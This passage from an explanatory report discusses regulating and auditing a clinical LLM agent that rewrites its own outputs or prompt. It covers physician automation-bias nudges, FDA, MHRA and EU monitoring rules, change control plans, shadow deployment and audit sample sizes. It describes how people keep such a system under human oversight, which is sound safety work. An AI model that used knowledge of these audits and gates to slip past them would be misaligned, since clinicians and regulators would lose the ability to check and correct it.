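Warnings to the treating doctor can reduce harm in the meantime. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice that was wrong in half the cases. Those who also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating from three other models scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice alone. Auditors shouldn't see such a rating, because it would reveal the graders' assessment.

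### What regulators require

None of the main regulators has yet set specific rules for an agent that revises its own output. The US Food and Drug Administration has come closest with its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the discussion paper contains 26 questions, some about agentic systems, and is neither draft nor final guidance.

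The monitoring options in the paper resemble the checks described here. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) lists the options as repeated benchmark tests against preset thresholds, clinician review of a sample of real inputs and outputs, and monitoring for declining performance. These are still suggestions, and in September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

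Software that supports doctors' decisions can fall outside US device regulation. One factor is how far a professional can independently evaluate the output, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest being able to check a recommendation is a weak safeguard by itself.

In September, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published the recommendations of its *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The government accepted all 44 on 6 October, and stronger monitoring after approval is among the ten priorities, but the response does not immediately change the law, as Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes. Existing rules in Great Britain already require manufacturers to monitor their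 devices in use and report serious incidents.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation imposes similar duties. The EU's AI Act will also require a monitoring plan for high-risk systems once that part of the law applies. Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the original assessment.

The US has a similar arrangement, called a predetermined change control plan, and the UK commission recommends one too, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. A manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the regulator accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

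An audit can treat each case as another output of one fixed system if the refinement loop revises only answers, but not if the loop rewrites the standing prompt, because that changes the system itself. The FDA's paper counts changes to prompts, guardrails and the logic that coordinates an agent's steps among the ways a device can evolve, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). A loop that can rewrite its prompt in any way would fit poorly into a change control plan, because nobody can describe its changes in advance.

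A hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by letting the loop generate prompts but not install them. It can first run a new prompt alongside the old one on current cases, without showing the new answers to the treating doctors. This is called shadow deployment, and Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists it among the kinds of clinical evidence the FDA is considering. Physicians can then audit both prompts' answers for the same patients.

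Each new prompt also restarts the count of clean cases. If physicians audit 30 random cases a week and find no harmful errors, the upper limit on a prompt's harmful error rate falls to about 1% after ten weeks, but it never falls below 9.5% if the loop installs a new prompt every week.
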